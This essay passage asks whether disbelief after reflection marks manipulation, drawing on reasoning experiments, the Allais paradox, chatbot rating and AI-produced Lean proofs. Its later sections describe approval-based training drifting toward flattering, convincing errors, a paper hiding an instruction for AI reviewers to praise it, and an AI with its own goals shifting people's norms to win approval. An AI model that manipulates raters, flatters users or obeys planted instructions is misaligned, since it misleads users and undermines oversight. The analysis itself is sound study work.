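Some behavioural economists use a similar standard when they give policy advice. They try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, then recommend policies that steer people towards those choices, on the grounds that people themselves would call their actual choices mistakes. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) object in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that these economists rarely explain what the error-free reasoning would consist of. Someone who picks x over y, y over z, and z over x has made at least one choice that needs correcting, but the inconsistency doesn't show which.

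Suppose that Ana prefers cake to fruit, fruit to cheese, and cheese to cake. An ideal Ana would be consistent, and she could get there by reversing any one of the three preferences:

| She reverses | Her new ranking |
|---|---|
| Cheese over cake | Cake, fruit, cheese |
| Cake over fruit | Fruit, cheese, cake |
| Fruit over cheese | Cheese, cake, fruit |

Each ranking puts a different option first, so knowing that the ideal Ana makes no errors of reasoning doesn't tell a waiter what to bring her.

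The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general doubt in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He considers the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Something like this view had been his best guess, but he came to worry that it is circular, gives no definite answer, and is too passive.

In a simple version of the circularity, someone has to choose the conditions of the ideal reflection, and Ana would presumably choose them using the values it is supposed to test. The answer might be indefinite because an Ana who spent a thousand years alone in a library could end up with different values from an Ana who spent them arguing with her friends. As for passivity, Carlsmith thinks that people can't go on for ever trying to match the self they would become, and must partly create themselves. He concludes in *On the limits of idealized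 values* that, without some strong empirical assumptions, the idealised self can't serve as an authoritative standard of value.

His worries are about values, and they matter much less when the dispute is about a fact. An ideal reasoner who counts Monty Hall games will find that swapping wins two thirds of them, whether she has spent her thousand years in a library or with friends. So for surprising truths, the main problem with idealised reflection is still that nobody can observe it. But manipulators often try to change what people want. A time-share salesman may say nothing false and still get a man to see himself as someone who deserves a second home. There may be no answer to whether the man's ideal self would want one.

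### Approving of the method

People can reject a conclusion without objecting to how someone argued for it. John Christman's account of autonomy concerns the way a person came to have a desire, and a defender of the reflection test could apply the same idea to beliefs. Ana would then have to say whether she objects to what her friend did. He gave her a reason, answered her questions and hid nothing. She might well say that she has no complaint about him and just thinks he is wrong. The revised test would then not wrongly classify what he did as manipulation.

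The revised test also catches plain deceit. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes imagines Bob getting someone to press a button by lying about what it does. The victim would object once he learned of the lie, but not before, so the test works only for people who know how the persuasion was done.

In the Monty Hall case, it matters whether people are asked if a method is fair before or after they see its result. Vos Savant proposed playing 400 games, and a critic who agreed beforehand that this was a fair way to find out could not reasonably reject it afterwards because he disliked the result. People who are asked afterwards tend to judge the method by its result. The players who noticed that swapping won more often, and decided that the computer program was biased, might have accepted the program as fair before the first round.

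Childbed fever is a harder case, because some of the critics objected to the method. Klein and the editorial writer in Paris attributed the fall in deaths to the rise and fall of epidemics. The figures for 1848 largely answered that objection, but Klein still did not approve, so the revised test would still classify the argument as an exploit when used on him.

The revised test does worst on continental drift, because careful people can be wrong about methods as well as conclusions. Many American geologists objected mainly to how Wegener worked. Longwell might have approved the argument, but Lake and Willis, who called Wegener an advocate, would have rejected it because of his method, which is what they would be judging in the revised test.

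The revision also doesn't help with cases of manipulation that the test misses. A loyal cult member will say she approves of the evening classes where she learned the cult's doctrine.

### Letting people argue

Someone who thinks about an argument alone can raise objections, but nobody answers them. Psychologists have studied what happens when somebody does answer, mostly using intellective problems, which Laughlin and Ellis defined in 1986 as problems with a demonstrably correct answer within some verbal or mathematical system. These problems are useful here because the right answer often strikes people as wrong.

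Groups usually follow a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". If one member understands the problem, the whole group adopts her answer, even if nobody else started with it. In one experiment, 70% to 80% of people in small groups solved the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone.

Laughlin and Ellis also said when to expect this. The members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who can solve it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

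A group might instead be following whoever sounds most sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this by replacing the speaker with a printed argument. They gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Most people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05. After answering, each student read an argument by an earlier participant, chosen at random, and could change their answer.

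In a second experiment, 215 people did a puzzle online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Linda is married. The researchers then gave the same puzzle to another 114 people with arguments picked at random, in case the ones they had chosen the first time were unusually good.

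| | Wrong answer, then read a sound argument | Right answer, then read an unsound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Three puzzles, on paper | 18 of 40 switched | 0 of 35 switched |
| Marriage puzzle | 65 of 166 switched | 0 of 19 switched |
| Marriage puzzle, random arguments | 41 of 83 switched | 0 of 20 switched |

The first row counts occasions, since each student solved three puzzles, and the other rows count people. All the changes were towards the truth. The samples in the right-hand column are small, and zero out of 39 people in the last two rows is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. But the difference from the left-hand column is far too large to be due to chance.

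The people who were wrong were not just guessing. In the main marriage experiment, 35% of them chose the top of the confidence scale, "as confident as the things I'm most confident about". This group was no less likely to change their minds than those who were less confident.

Trouche and colleagues also checked whether people were simply falling for the style of the argument. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which does depend on whether Linda is married, and showed people the same arguments. Only 1 of the 26 people who had correctly said that nobody could tell switched to the wrong answer, whereas the arguments had persuaded about four in ten people on the original question, where they were sound.

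Face-to-face discussion did better than print. Of 87 students in Neuchâtel, 22% solved the marriage puzzle alone and 63% after talking in groups of three to five. All 11 groups in which at least one member had the right answer adopted it, and in five of them one person persuaded everyone else. The researchers excluded another group, which kept the usual wrong answer even though a member had solved the puzzle. Its members argued that widowers and people in civil unions are neither married nor unmarried. That is a fair complaint about the wording, much like the complaint that Monty Hall was free to withhold the offer.

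### How far a surprising answer spreads

Persuading a profession is different from persuading four people round a table. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) reports an experiment with 226 first-year students at the University of Lyon, split into 12 groups of about 19. Everyone first answered the bat and ball puzzle and the marriage puzzle alone. Then half the groups could discuss their answers with the people sitting around them, while the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers.

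In the groups that talked, the right answer spread quickly from one set of neighbours to the next, even where only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 people had started with it. Seeing other people's answers without discussion had almost no effect. In one group that talked, nobody started with the right answer, and the group stayed wrong.

The researchers then tested whether an argument becomes less persuasive as people pass it on. They gave the marriage puzzle to 423 people online in eight "generations". People in each generation read a sound argument from someone in the previous generation who had first answered incorrectly, and then wrote their own. The arguments in the eighth generation were about as persuasive as those in the first. People had evidently understood the reasoning and rebuilt it in their own words, since some wrote fuller arguments than they had read. In a follow-up, 18 of the 26 people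 whom an incomplete argument had persuaded then wrote a complete one.

But a single written argument still left many people unmoved. In that follow-up, complete arguments persuaded 50% of the people who had started out wrong, and only 33% could then give a complete argument themselves. A model by Claidière and colleagues shows how much this matters. In each generation, a tenth of people find the right answer alone. Everyone else hears one argument from a random member of the previous generation and, if it is a sound one, accepts it and can pass it on with probability e. The share p who have the right argument settles where

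p = 0.1 + 0.9 × e × p, so p = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9e).

When e is 33%, the measured value, only about 14% of people end up with the right argument. The share is 18% when e is 50% and 53% when e is 90%. If each person hears three arguments and e is 50%, the share rises to about 49%. It can't go above 55% however many arguments they hear, because the model assumes that half of the people who need persuading can't be persuaded by any argument. A reflection test applied to this imaginary population would therefore classify a sound argument as an exploit for nearly half its members, even after generations of debate.

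Claidière and colleagues also found that telling people that 45 of 50 others had chosen the right answer changed nobody's mind. When the experimenters told people the right answer, 39% accepted it, and 78% did when an argument came with it. But only 7 of the 22 people who took the answer on trust could explain it, and passing on "the experimenters told us" as an argument persuaded only 4 of 28 people.

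So people can use argument to tell sound claims from unsound ones when they have what they need to follow it. A repaired test could discount a person's disbelief until she has argued the matter through with someone who accepts the claim. People would probably need to be told to do this. In six studies by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, every sample underestimated how much discussion helps with the Wason task, including one made up of psychologists who study reasoning. Even people who had just solved the task in a group underestimated it.

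### Beyond puzzles with an answer

The effect weakens even within arithmetic. Trouche and colleagues ran a version of their group experiment with 151 French children aged about 10. On two of the three problems, nearly every group in which one child had the right answer adopted it. In the other problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, because he spends €140 and receives €160, but many people say €10. Only 8 of the 13 groups in which somebody had the right answer adopted it, and confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed.

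The researchers suspect that the children who answered correctly could add up the sums but couldn't explain what was wrong with the other answer. The collector seems to lose €10 when he buys the stamp back for more than he sold it for, and adding up the totals doesn't remove that impression. In an earlier study, the share of undergraduates who gave the tempting wrong answer fell from 46% to 12% when the story was changed to involve two different objects. Erdős wanted the same kind of help when he asked for a reason instead of a diagram.

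Argument can also fail because the listeners lack a concept they need. In a study by Levin and Druyan, 13-year-olds gave more wrong answers to a physics problem after discussing it than before. The problem required them to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation, which they had probably never learned to do. Trouche and colleagues think that the children with the wrong answer may have had the more sensible arguments, given what they knew. They make a similar point about problems with base rates. Untrained participants can't be expected to discover Bayes' theorem for themselves, and arguments for the standard answer persuaded people no better than arguments against it.

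The Monty Hall puzzle is probably closer to those problems than to the bat and ball. Its answer can be demonstrated, but a listener has to see why the host's choice of door is evidence, and Vazsonyi never found an explanation that convinced many people. Neither group of researchers tried the puzzle, so we can only guess how well discussion would work. It would very likely work better than vos Savant's column, since magazine readers can't raise questions or objections as they follow the argument.

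The debates over childbed fever and continental drift did not meet the conditions that Laughlin and Ellis set. Nobody in Vienna could demonstrate how hand washing worked, because nobody knew about the bacterium, and geologists in 1926 had not yet seen the magnetic stripes. In both debates, people were mostly weighing incomplete evidence. The geologists who met at Gander in 1967 reached a sensible agreement about the rocks along the Atlantic, but by then the stripes had persuaded many of them.

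Motives also affect whether discussion helps. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, it seems to help when people disagree but have the same incentives and argue with open minds. Students solving a puzzle in class fit that description, but Klein did not, because younger professors were using Semmelweis's results to take power from him and he had a lot to lose by agreeing with them.

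Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have had little attachment to their wrong answers, and that scientists may be far more attached to their views. They reply that revolutionary theories spread quickly once the evidence is good, sometimes within a few years, and cite Oreskes's work on continental drift. Their reply fits the years after 1963 but does little to explain the fifty years before, when advocates of drift had arguments but lacked the evidence that would have made those arguments demonstrative.

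These experiments don't test how well argument works against someone who wants to deceive. The unsound arguments were honest mistakes by earlier participants, and nobody had refined them to be more persuasive. A practised salesman might be much better at talking a group of four into a wrong answer than a student who sincerely thinks the ball costs 10 cents. Trouche and colleagues mention an older experiment in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

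### Checking the claim

An external check gives the right verdict on all three claims. A class can settle the Monty Hall problem in one lesson by counting wins. The death rates in the two Viennese clinics had established the value of handwashing by the end of 1848, at least for anyone willing to treat the midwives' clinic as a control. Magnetic stripes on the seafloor had established continental drift by about 1966.

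But a test that relies on such checks is hardly a reflection test any more. People asked what someone would think after reflection because they had no agreed way to settle the question and didn't want an outsider to decide it for her. Her reaction adds little once a check exists, and until then, as with Wegener in 1912, the repaired test gives no result.

Checking the claim also doesn't show whether anyone manipulated her. If someone mentions plane crashes to scare a traveller off a flight, looking up the crashes would only confirm that they happened. Ruling out manipulation requires checking how the speaker used the facts as well as whether they are true.

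The repairs compare like this:

| Repair | Monty Hall | Handwashing | Continental drift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Works for Erdős within days, and for others much later | Takes years, in some cases decades | Takes over fifty years, and never works for Jeffreys | Much too slow for a swindle |
| Ideal reasoner | Works | Works | Works | Nobody can observe the verdict |
| Approving of the method | Works if people judge the method before they see the result | Fails for Klein | Fails for Lake and Willis | Careful people can reject a sound method |
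| Argument with others | Probably helps | Failed while the bacterium was unknown | Failed until the new evidence | Listeners must be able to recognise a right answer |
| External check | Works within a lesson | Works by the end of 1848 | Works by about 1966 | Does without reflection, and needs a check to exist |

Only ideal reflection and the external check work in every column, and both base the verdict on the facts instead of the person's own doubts. The other repairs still use those doubts, but they reduce false alarms, most effectively where the claim is easy to demonstrate.

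### Savage changes his mind

Some disputes can't be settled by measuring anything. At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, the American statistician Leonard Savage presented a theory of how a rational person chooses between gambles. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers violated one of his own theory's axioms.

In the version that Savage later published, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the number:

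| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Many people agree with him. Gamble 1 makes you rich for certain, and it seems foolish to risk that. With Gambles 3 and 4 you will probably win nothing, so you may as well go for the larger prize.

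The axiom that he broke rests on what Savage called the sure-thing principle, under which you ignore any outcome that is the same whichever gamble you choose. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 2, and the same in Gamble 3 as in Gamble 4. If you ignore those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should also prefer 3 to 4.

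The same conflict shows up in algebra. Let u stand for how much a person values each prize. Under Savage's theory, she should choose the gamble with the higher average u. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u(nothing). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that it is smaller, and no way of valuing the prizes makes both true.

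Savage thought about the tickets, changed his preference to Gamble 3, and wrote of the change, "I have corrected an error." Dietrich and colleagues also quote him as admitting, "I still feel an intuitive attraction to those preferences." They reconstruct his reasoning and find it sound. In their account, his preference changed when he looked at the gambles in a different way, and he did not start from the belief that rationality required him to obey the axiom.

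Allais asked Savage plain questions over lunch and hid nothing, but a reflection test would count those questions as an exploit because Savage disowned his answers after careful thought. Many people stand by the answers that Savage took back.

Psychologists could test whether people would stand by their choices after hearing the other side. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people gambles that tested the axiom, showed each of them an argument for the position they had not taken, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern. The sample was small, and nobody stood to win any money.

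A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money. At first, 60 of them broke the axiom. These 60 read Savage's argument, and 32 changed their choices to obey the axiom. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 changed their choices in a way that broke it. The total who broke the axiom went from 60 to 61.

In the puzzles about the ball and the marriage, people switched answers in only one direction. Here each argument persuaded about the same number of people to switch. We would expect that if neither side could demonstrate its answer, though it doesn't prove that no answer exists. Other evidence favours Savage. When Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people in 2022 which rules they wanted their choices to follow, 83% picked the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of those people then broke it. When the researchers pointed this out, 34%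 of the rule-breakers changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and about half did neither.

None of the repairs settles the dispute. More time didn't, because Savage and Allais never agreed. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) traces this to different ideas about what an axiom is for. Savage meant his axioms as general descriptions of choice, while Allais treated each one as a factual claim that observation could refute. Appealing to an ideal reasoner would help only if people agreed on whether such a reasoner obeys the axiom, which is the point in dispute. Playing the gambles thousands of times would show how much each pays on average, which both men could have calculated.

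The economist Itzhak Gilboa suggests that a way of behaving is rational for someone if she doesn't want to change it after seeing it analysed. By that standard Savage's first choices were irrational for Savage, but the same choices were rational for the 17 people in Osnabrück who kept them after reading his argument. This may be a reasonable standard for rationality, but it gives strange results when applied to manipulation. All 60 people who had broken the axiom read the same argument, yet a reflection test would classify it as honest persuasion for the 32 who then obeyed the axiom and as an exploit for the 28 who went on breaking it.

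## What does this mean for people who judge the answers of AI systems?

Companies that build chatbots use people's judgments to train them. In a common method, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company trains a second program to score answers by predicting these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so its answers score higher. A rater's disbelief therefore affects what the chatbot later tells other people.

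A person who rates a chatbot's answers can go wrong in two ways. If she treats her disbelief as a sign of manipulation, she raises false alarms, and training on her ratings pushes the chatbot away from surprising truths. If she ignores her disbelief and rewards whatever reads well, she misses manipulative answers, and training makes them more common.

### What approval rewards

A standard formula for turning choices into scores says that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B is

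1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score)).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that 50% of raters will prefer each one. Suppose that one answer to the Monty Hall problem correctly says to swap, another says that swapping makes no difference, and only 20% of raters prefer the correct answer. The formula fits their choices if the correct answer scores 1.39 lower than the wrong one, because the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.8 is −1.39. Hiring ten times as many raters would give a more precise estimate of that gap, but the correct answer would still score lower.

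The scores also reward agreement with whoever is asking. If Ana writes that she thinks 0.999… is slightly less than 1 and asks whether she is right, she will probably prefer the answer "yes." A chatbot trained on enough choices like hers will tend to tell people what they already believe.

In a made-up example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers of four kinds, including surprising truths and convincing errors. Raters approve some of each kind, and the company trains the next version to give the four kinds in the same proportions as the approved answers. The company then repeats the process.

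| | Raters approve | Share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and expected | 90% | 60% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| Sound but surprising | 30% | 10% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Plainly flawed | 10% | 20% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Flawed but convincing | 80% | 10% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

The chatbot has improved, since flawed answers have fallen from 30% to about 12%. But surprising truths have almost disappeared, and 97% of the remaining errors are convincing. Real training changes a model more gradually and less predictably than in this example, so only the direction of these changes matters. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warned about changes in this direction.

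The loss of surprising truths is the harder of the two problems to notice, because nobody complains about an answer that a chatbot has stopped giving. It could be worse if raters mark such answers as manipulative and not just wrong, because the chatbot may then learn to stop arguing for unpopular conclusions as well as to change its own. Readers would lose the reasons that could have changed their minds.

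A judge who misses manipulation approves something she would have rejected if she had seen how it worked. This can happen even when she sees nothing to disbelieve. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper with an instruction for AI models to review it favourably, hidden in one of its figures in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. A reviewer who pasted the paper into a chatbot would have seen only a reasonable-looking report.

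Developers can avoid some of this by rewarding a model directly for correct answers where a program can check them, as it can with arithmetic and much computer code. Elsewhere, they still need human judgment. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers training an AI to share people's general sense of which conversations are good and which are bad, in the hope that it would then avoid manipulation. He expects this to look like the obvious solution to people who work on language models, but an AI with strong goals of its own could gradually shift people's sense of what is acceptable, so that its behaviour kept winning approval.

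### Counting changed minds

Developers could also measure how far a model changes people's beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read information cards. Afterwards everyone rated the belief again and chose whether to act on it, which in one task meant committing money.

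The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both kinds of conversation. In one kind, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in the other, they told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The model could change what people believed and did, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

Nobody in these studies got a balanced account, since even the cards favoured one side. The studies varied how the model argued but didn't compare true claims with false ones. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of belief, whether it came from good reasons or from a trick. A large shift therefore shows that the model is influential, but a judge still has to find out how it influenced people.

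Earlier findings make it harder to judge AI answers well. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that including more facts in a model's answers persuaded people more than tailoring the answers to the reader or using a larger model. Other studies found that models could be more persuasive than people paid to persuade, and even than political consultants. It is reassuring that facts persuade people if the facts are right, but a rater with five minutes can't check twenty of them, so she may end up rewarding answers for how many facts they contain.

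AI systems can also influence people to believe things that are true. In a 2024 study in *Science*, talking to a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. Retraction Watch reports that the journal has since issued an expression of concern because the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. The researchers say the result holds up in a new analysis. If it does, a rule against changing people's minds would have stopped a chatbot from doing something useful.

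### Does an explainer have to care what you believe?

A developer might instead try to build an AI that has no preference about what people end up believing. It would share relevant information without selecting it to steer anyone towards a particular view. Byrnes thinks this idea fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation and has a lot in its favour.

He rejects it because some truths are surprising. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to work out true and important things and explain them to people, and he doubts that an AI could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood it. He wants something like "a disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and plans how to set them straight. Such planning aims to influence what the listener believes, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, it may also change what the listener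 wants.

Marilyn vos Savant is a good example of what he has in mind. She could have given the right answer once and stopped, but she kept looking for an explanation that would work because she cared whether her readers saw that she was right.

But an explainer can care whether people understand an argument without caring whether they accept it. Ana's friend could aim to have Ana put the argument about 0.999… in her own words and say which step she rejects and what would change her mind. He would have succeeded once she could do that, even if she still disagreed. An AI with this goal would have a reason to improve its explanations, but not to hide objections or wear people down.

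This reply works better for sound arguments, because most people who fully understand a sound argument will accept it, so aiming for understanding and aiming for agreement lead to the same result. The danger is an AI that is sincerely wrong. If it missed the mistake in the two envelopes puzzle, it might treat every correct doubt as confusion and patiently talk people out of each one. An AI that aimed only for understanding would at least stop when the listener could state the argument and still rejected it.

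Developers would also need to measure understanding. Asking people whether they understand is a poor test, because a false sense of clarity feels much like real understanding. It is better to have them write out the argument, as some participants in the marriage puzzle experiments did. Byrnes would probably still worry about how the AI described its own behaviour. He says people who are good at influencing others usually think of what they do as counsel or inspiration, and an AI might do the same.

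Mathematics offers another way around the problem, because a program that checks proofs can establish that a result is true without explaining it to anyone. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians suddenly had hundreds of chances to see how much such a check resolves.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts claimed progress on 372 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average published result took about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the results came with computer-checked proofs. OpenAI said some of the others could contain errors.

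Some mathematicians reacted much as vos Savant's readers had. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the high-profile results, it called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Some of the manuscripts' answers also contradicted what experts had believed.

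An editor with fifty other papers to read can reasonably reject an unreadable one, even if it is right. Mathematicians also had good reasons to be wary of this source. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he had missed.

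In February 2026, several AI models attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems chosen by leading mathematicians. OpenAI thought at least five of its answers were probably correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* notes that experts had rejected another answer the company had been confident about. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that some flawed proofs misrepresented a known result as stronger than it is, while others buried the crucial mistake in a long, tedious calculation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, contrasted the models with students, who make errors unintentionally.

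A reader's sense of plausibility is a poor defence against convincing errors like those in the made-up table. It was also becoming a poor guide to what the newer model could do. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the October results to be correct or fixable, though some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve, which would help readers estimate how often it succeeds.

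Errors turned up within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a wrong sign and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more. Lee says that some of the corrected mistakes had invalidated the results. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more would follow. Unlike disbelief, the wrong sign is evidence that anyone who can follow the argument can check.

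### What a checked proof settles

Lean is a language for writing proofs in such small steps that a computer can check each one. In the later counts, about 42% of the main October results had Lean proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, such proofs are meant "to remove expertise and persuasion from the picture".

Long proofs show why that helps. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His first version had problems, and the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. Small risks of error add up over that many pages, as the listeners Adeimantus described suspected they did over a series of questions from Socrates. A computer finished checking Helfgott's result in November 2026. The same month, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of another very long proof, which mathematicians had built up over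 many years. The company said it had found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable, which the human experts had apparently missed or let stand.

Lean also settled, or nearly settled, a question that most experts had got wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, no method could beat 2^(cn) in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0, so doubling the number of variables would roughly square the time. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a method faster than the hypothesis allows, with a Lean proof, and Anthropic also announced a disproof.

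Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, agreed to organise an independent review of OpenAI's claimed refutation with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they asked for all the raw data and said that their involvement should not count as certification. The result surprised Paturi, but he helped examine it and didn't take his surprise as evidence of a trick. A month later, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation had appeared.

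People still have to judge some things after a Lean check, most importantly whether the statement at the top of the file means what they think it means. In Lean's whole numbers, for example, 2 − 3 is 0 because there are no negative whole numbers. So 2 − 3 + 3 is 3, and a careless author could get Lean to approve a formula that fails in ordinary arithmetic. The Lean version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result differs from the paper's, but the difference is harmless. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on running time, which still refutes the hypothesis.

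The paper and the Lean file can also contain different proofs. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem. But readers who were studying the paper because Lean had approved "the proof" were relying on a check of a different proof.

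Lean also doesn't show that a result is new or worth having. Even if one of the ten Erdős solutions had a valid Lean proof, Bloom would still have been right to object.

### Doubt after the check

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Disbelief on the first day was reasonable, because people had claimed to prove it many times before and nobody could read 17 million lines.

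The next day, the two organisations behind Lean and its main proof library said they had "full confidence" in the result. According to Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, one critic claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a fatal flaw, and two days after the organisations' statement she repeated that the code did not prove the hypothesis. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared her claims. Alpöge had also confused people by joking that the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and he later apologised.

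Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that his colleagues then cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran several checking programs on the shortened version and found no errors. Sutherland's own checks were also favourable.

A doubter can still be right after a check like that, but few kinds of error remain possible. The statement might not match the real problem, the proof might rely on an assumption that it shouldn't, or the checking programs might share a fault. Others can examine each of these. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) raised the first, noting shortly after the announcement that nobody outside the team had yet reported comparing the statement with the real problem. Someone who says only that the proof can't be right gives others no reason to agree.

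The proof is still hard to understand. Alpöge wrote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Rubinstein's account for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete. Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a person to find the disproof of his hypothesis and explain their thinking. Like Erdős after the simulation, these mathematicians have good grounds for believing a result and still want to know why it is true. So Byrnes has a point about explanation, but people can learn that something is true from a system that does nothing to persuade them.

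### Where to spend the checks

Most questions people ask chatbots cannot be settled by a formal proof in Lean. A rater judging an answer about a rash or a pension can look up some of the facts. She can check only a small share of answers closely, and her disbelief can help her choose which ones.

In the first round of the made-up example, raters reject 330 of the 1,000 answers, and 130 of those are sound. They approve 670, and 100 of those are flawed. If they recheck 50 answers at random, they will find about 20 sound ones if they choose from the rejected answers, or about 7 errors if they choose from the approved ones. Checking the rejected answers looks like the better use of time, unless approving an error does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as losing a sound answer, as it often might in medicine.

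A rater who checks only the answers she doubts will never find the 80 convincing errors she approved. She also has to check some answers she likes, and somebody else should probably choose which ones, because she has no doubts to guide her.

Companies could also ask raters to record disbelief and manipulation separately. Disbelief is useful information about an answer and is easy to report. Saying that an answer was misleading is a more serious charge, so raters could have to support it by pointing to the invented fact, the missing objection or the false urgency. Ana could then record that she doesn't believe 0.999… equals 1 without the chatbot losing points for manipulation.
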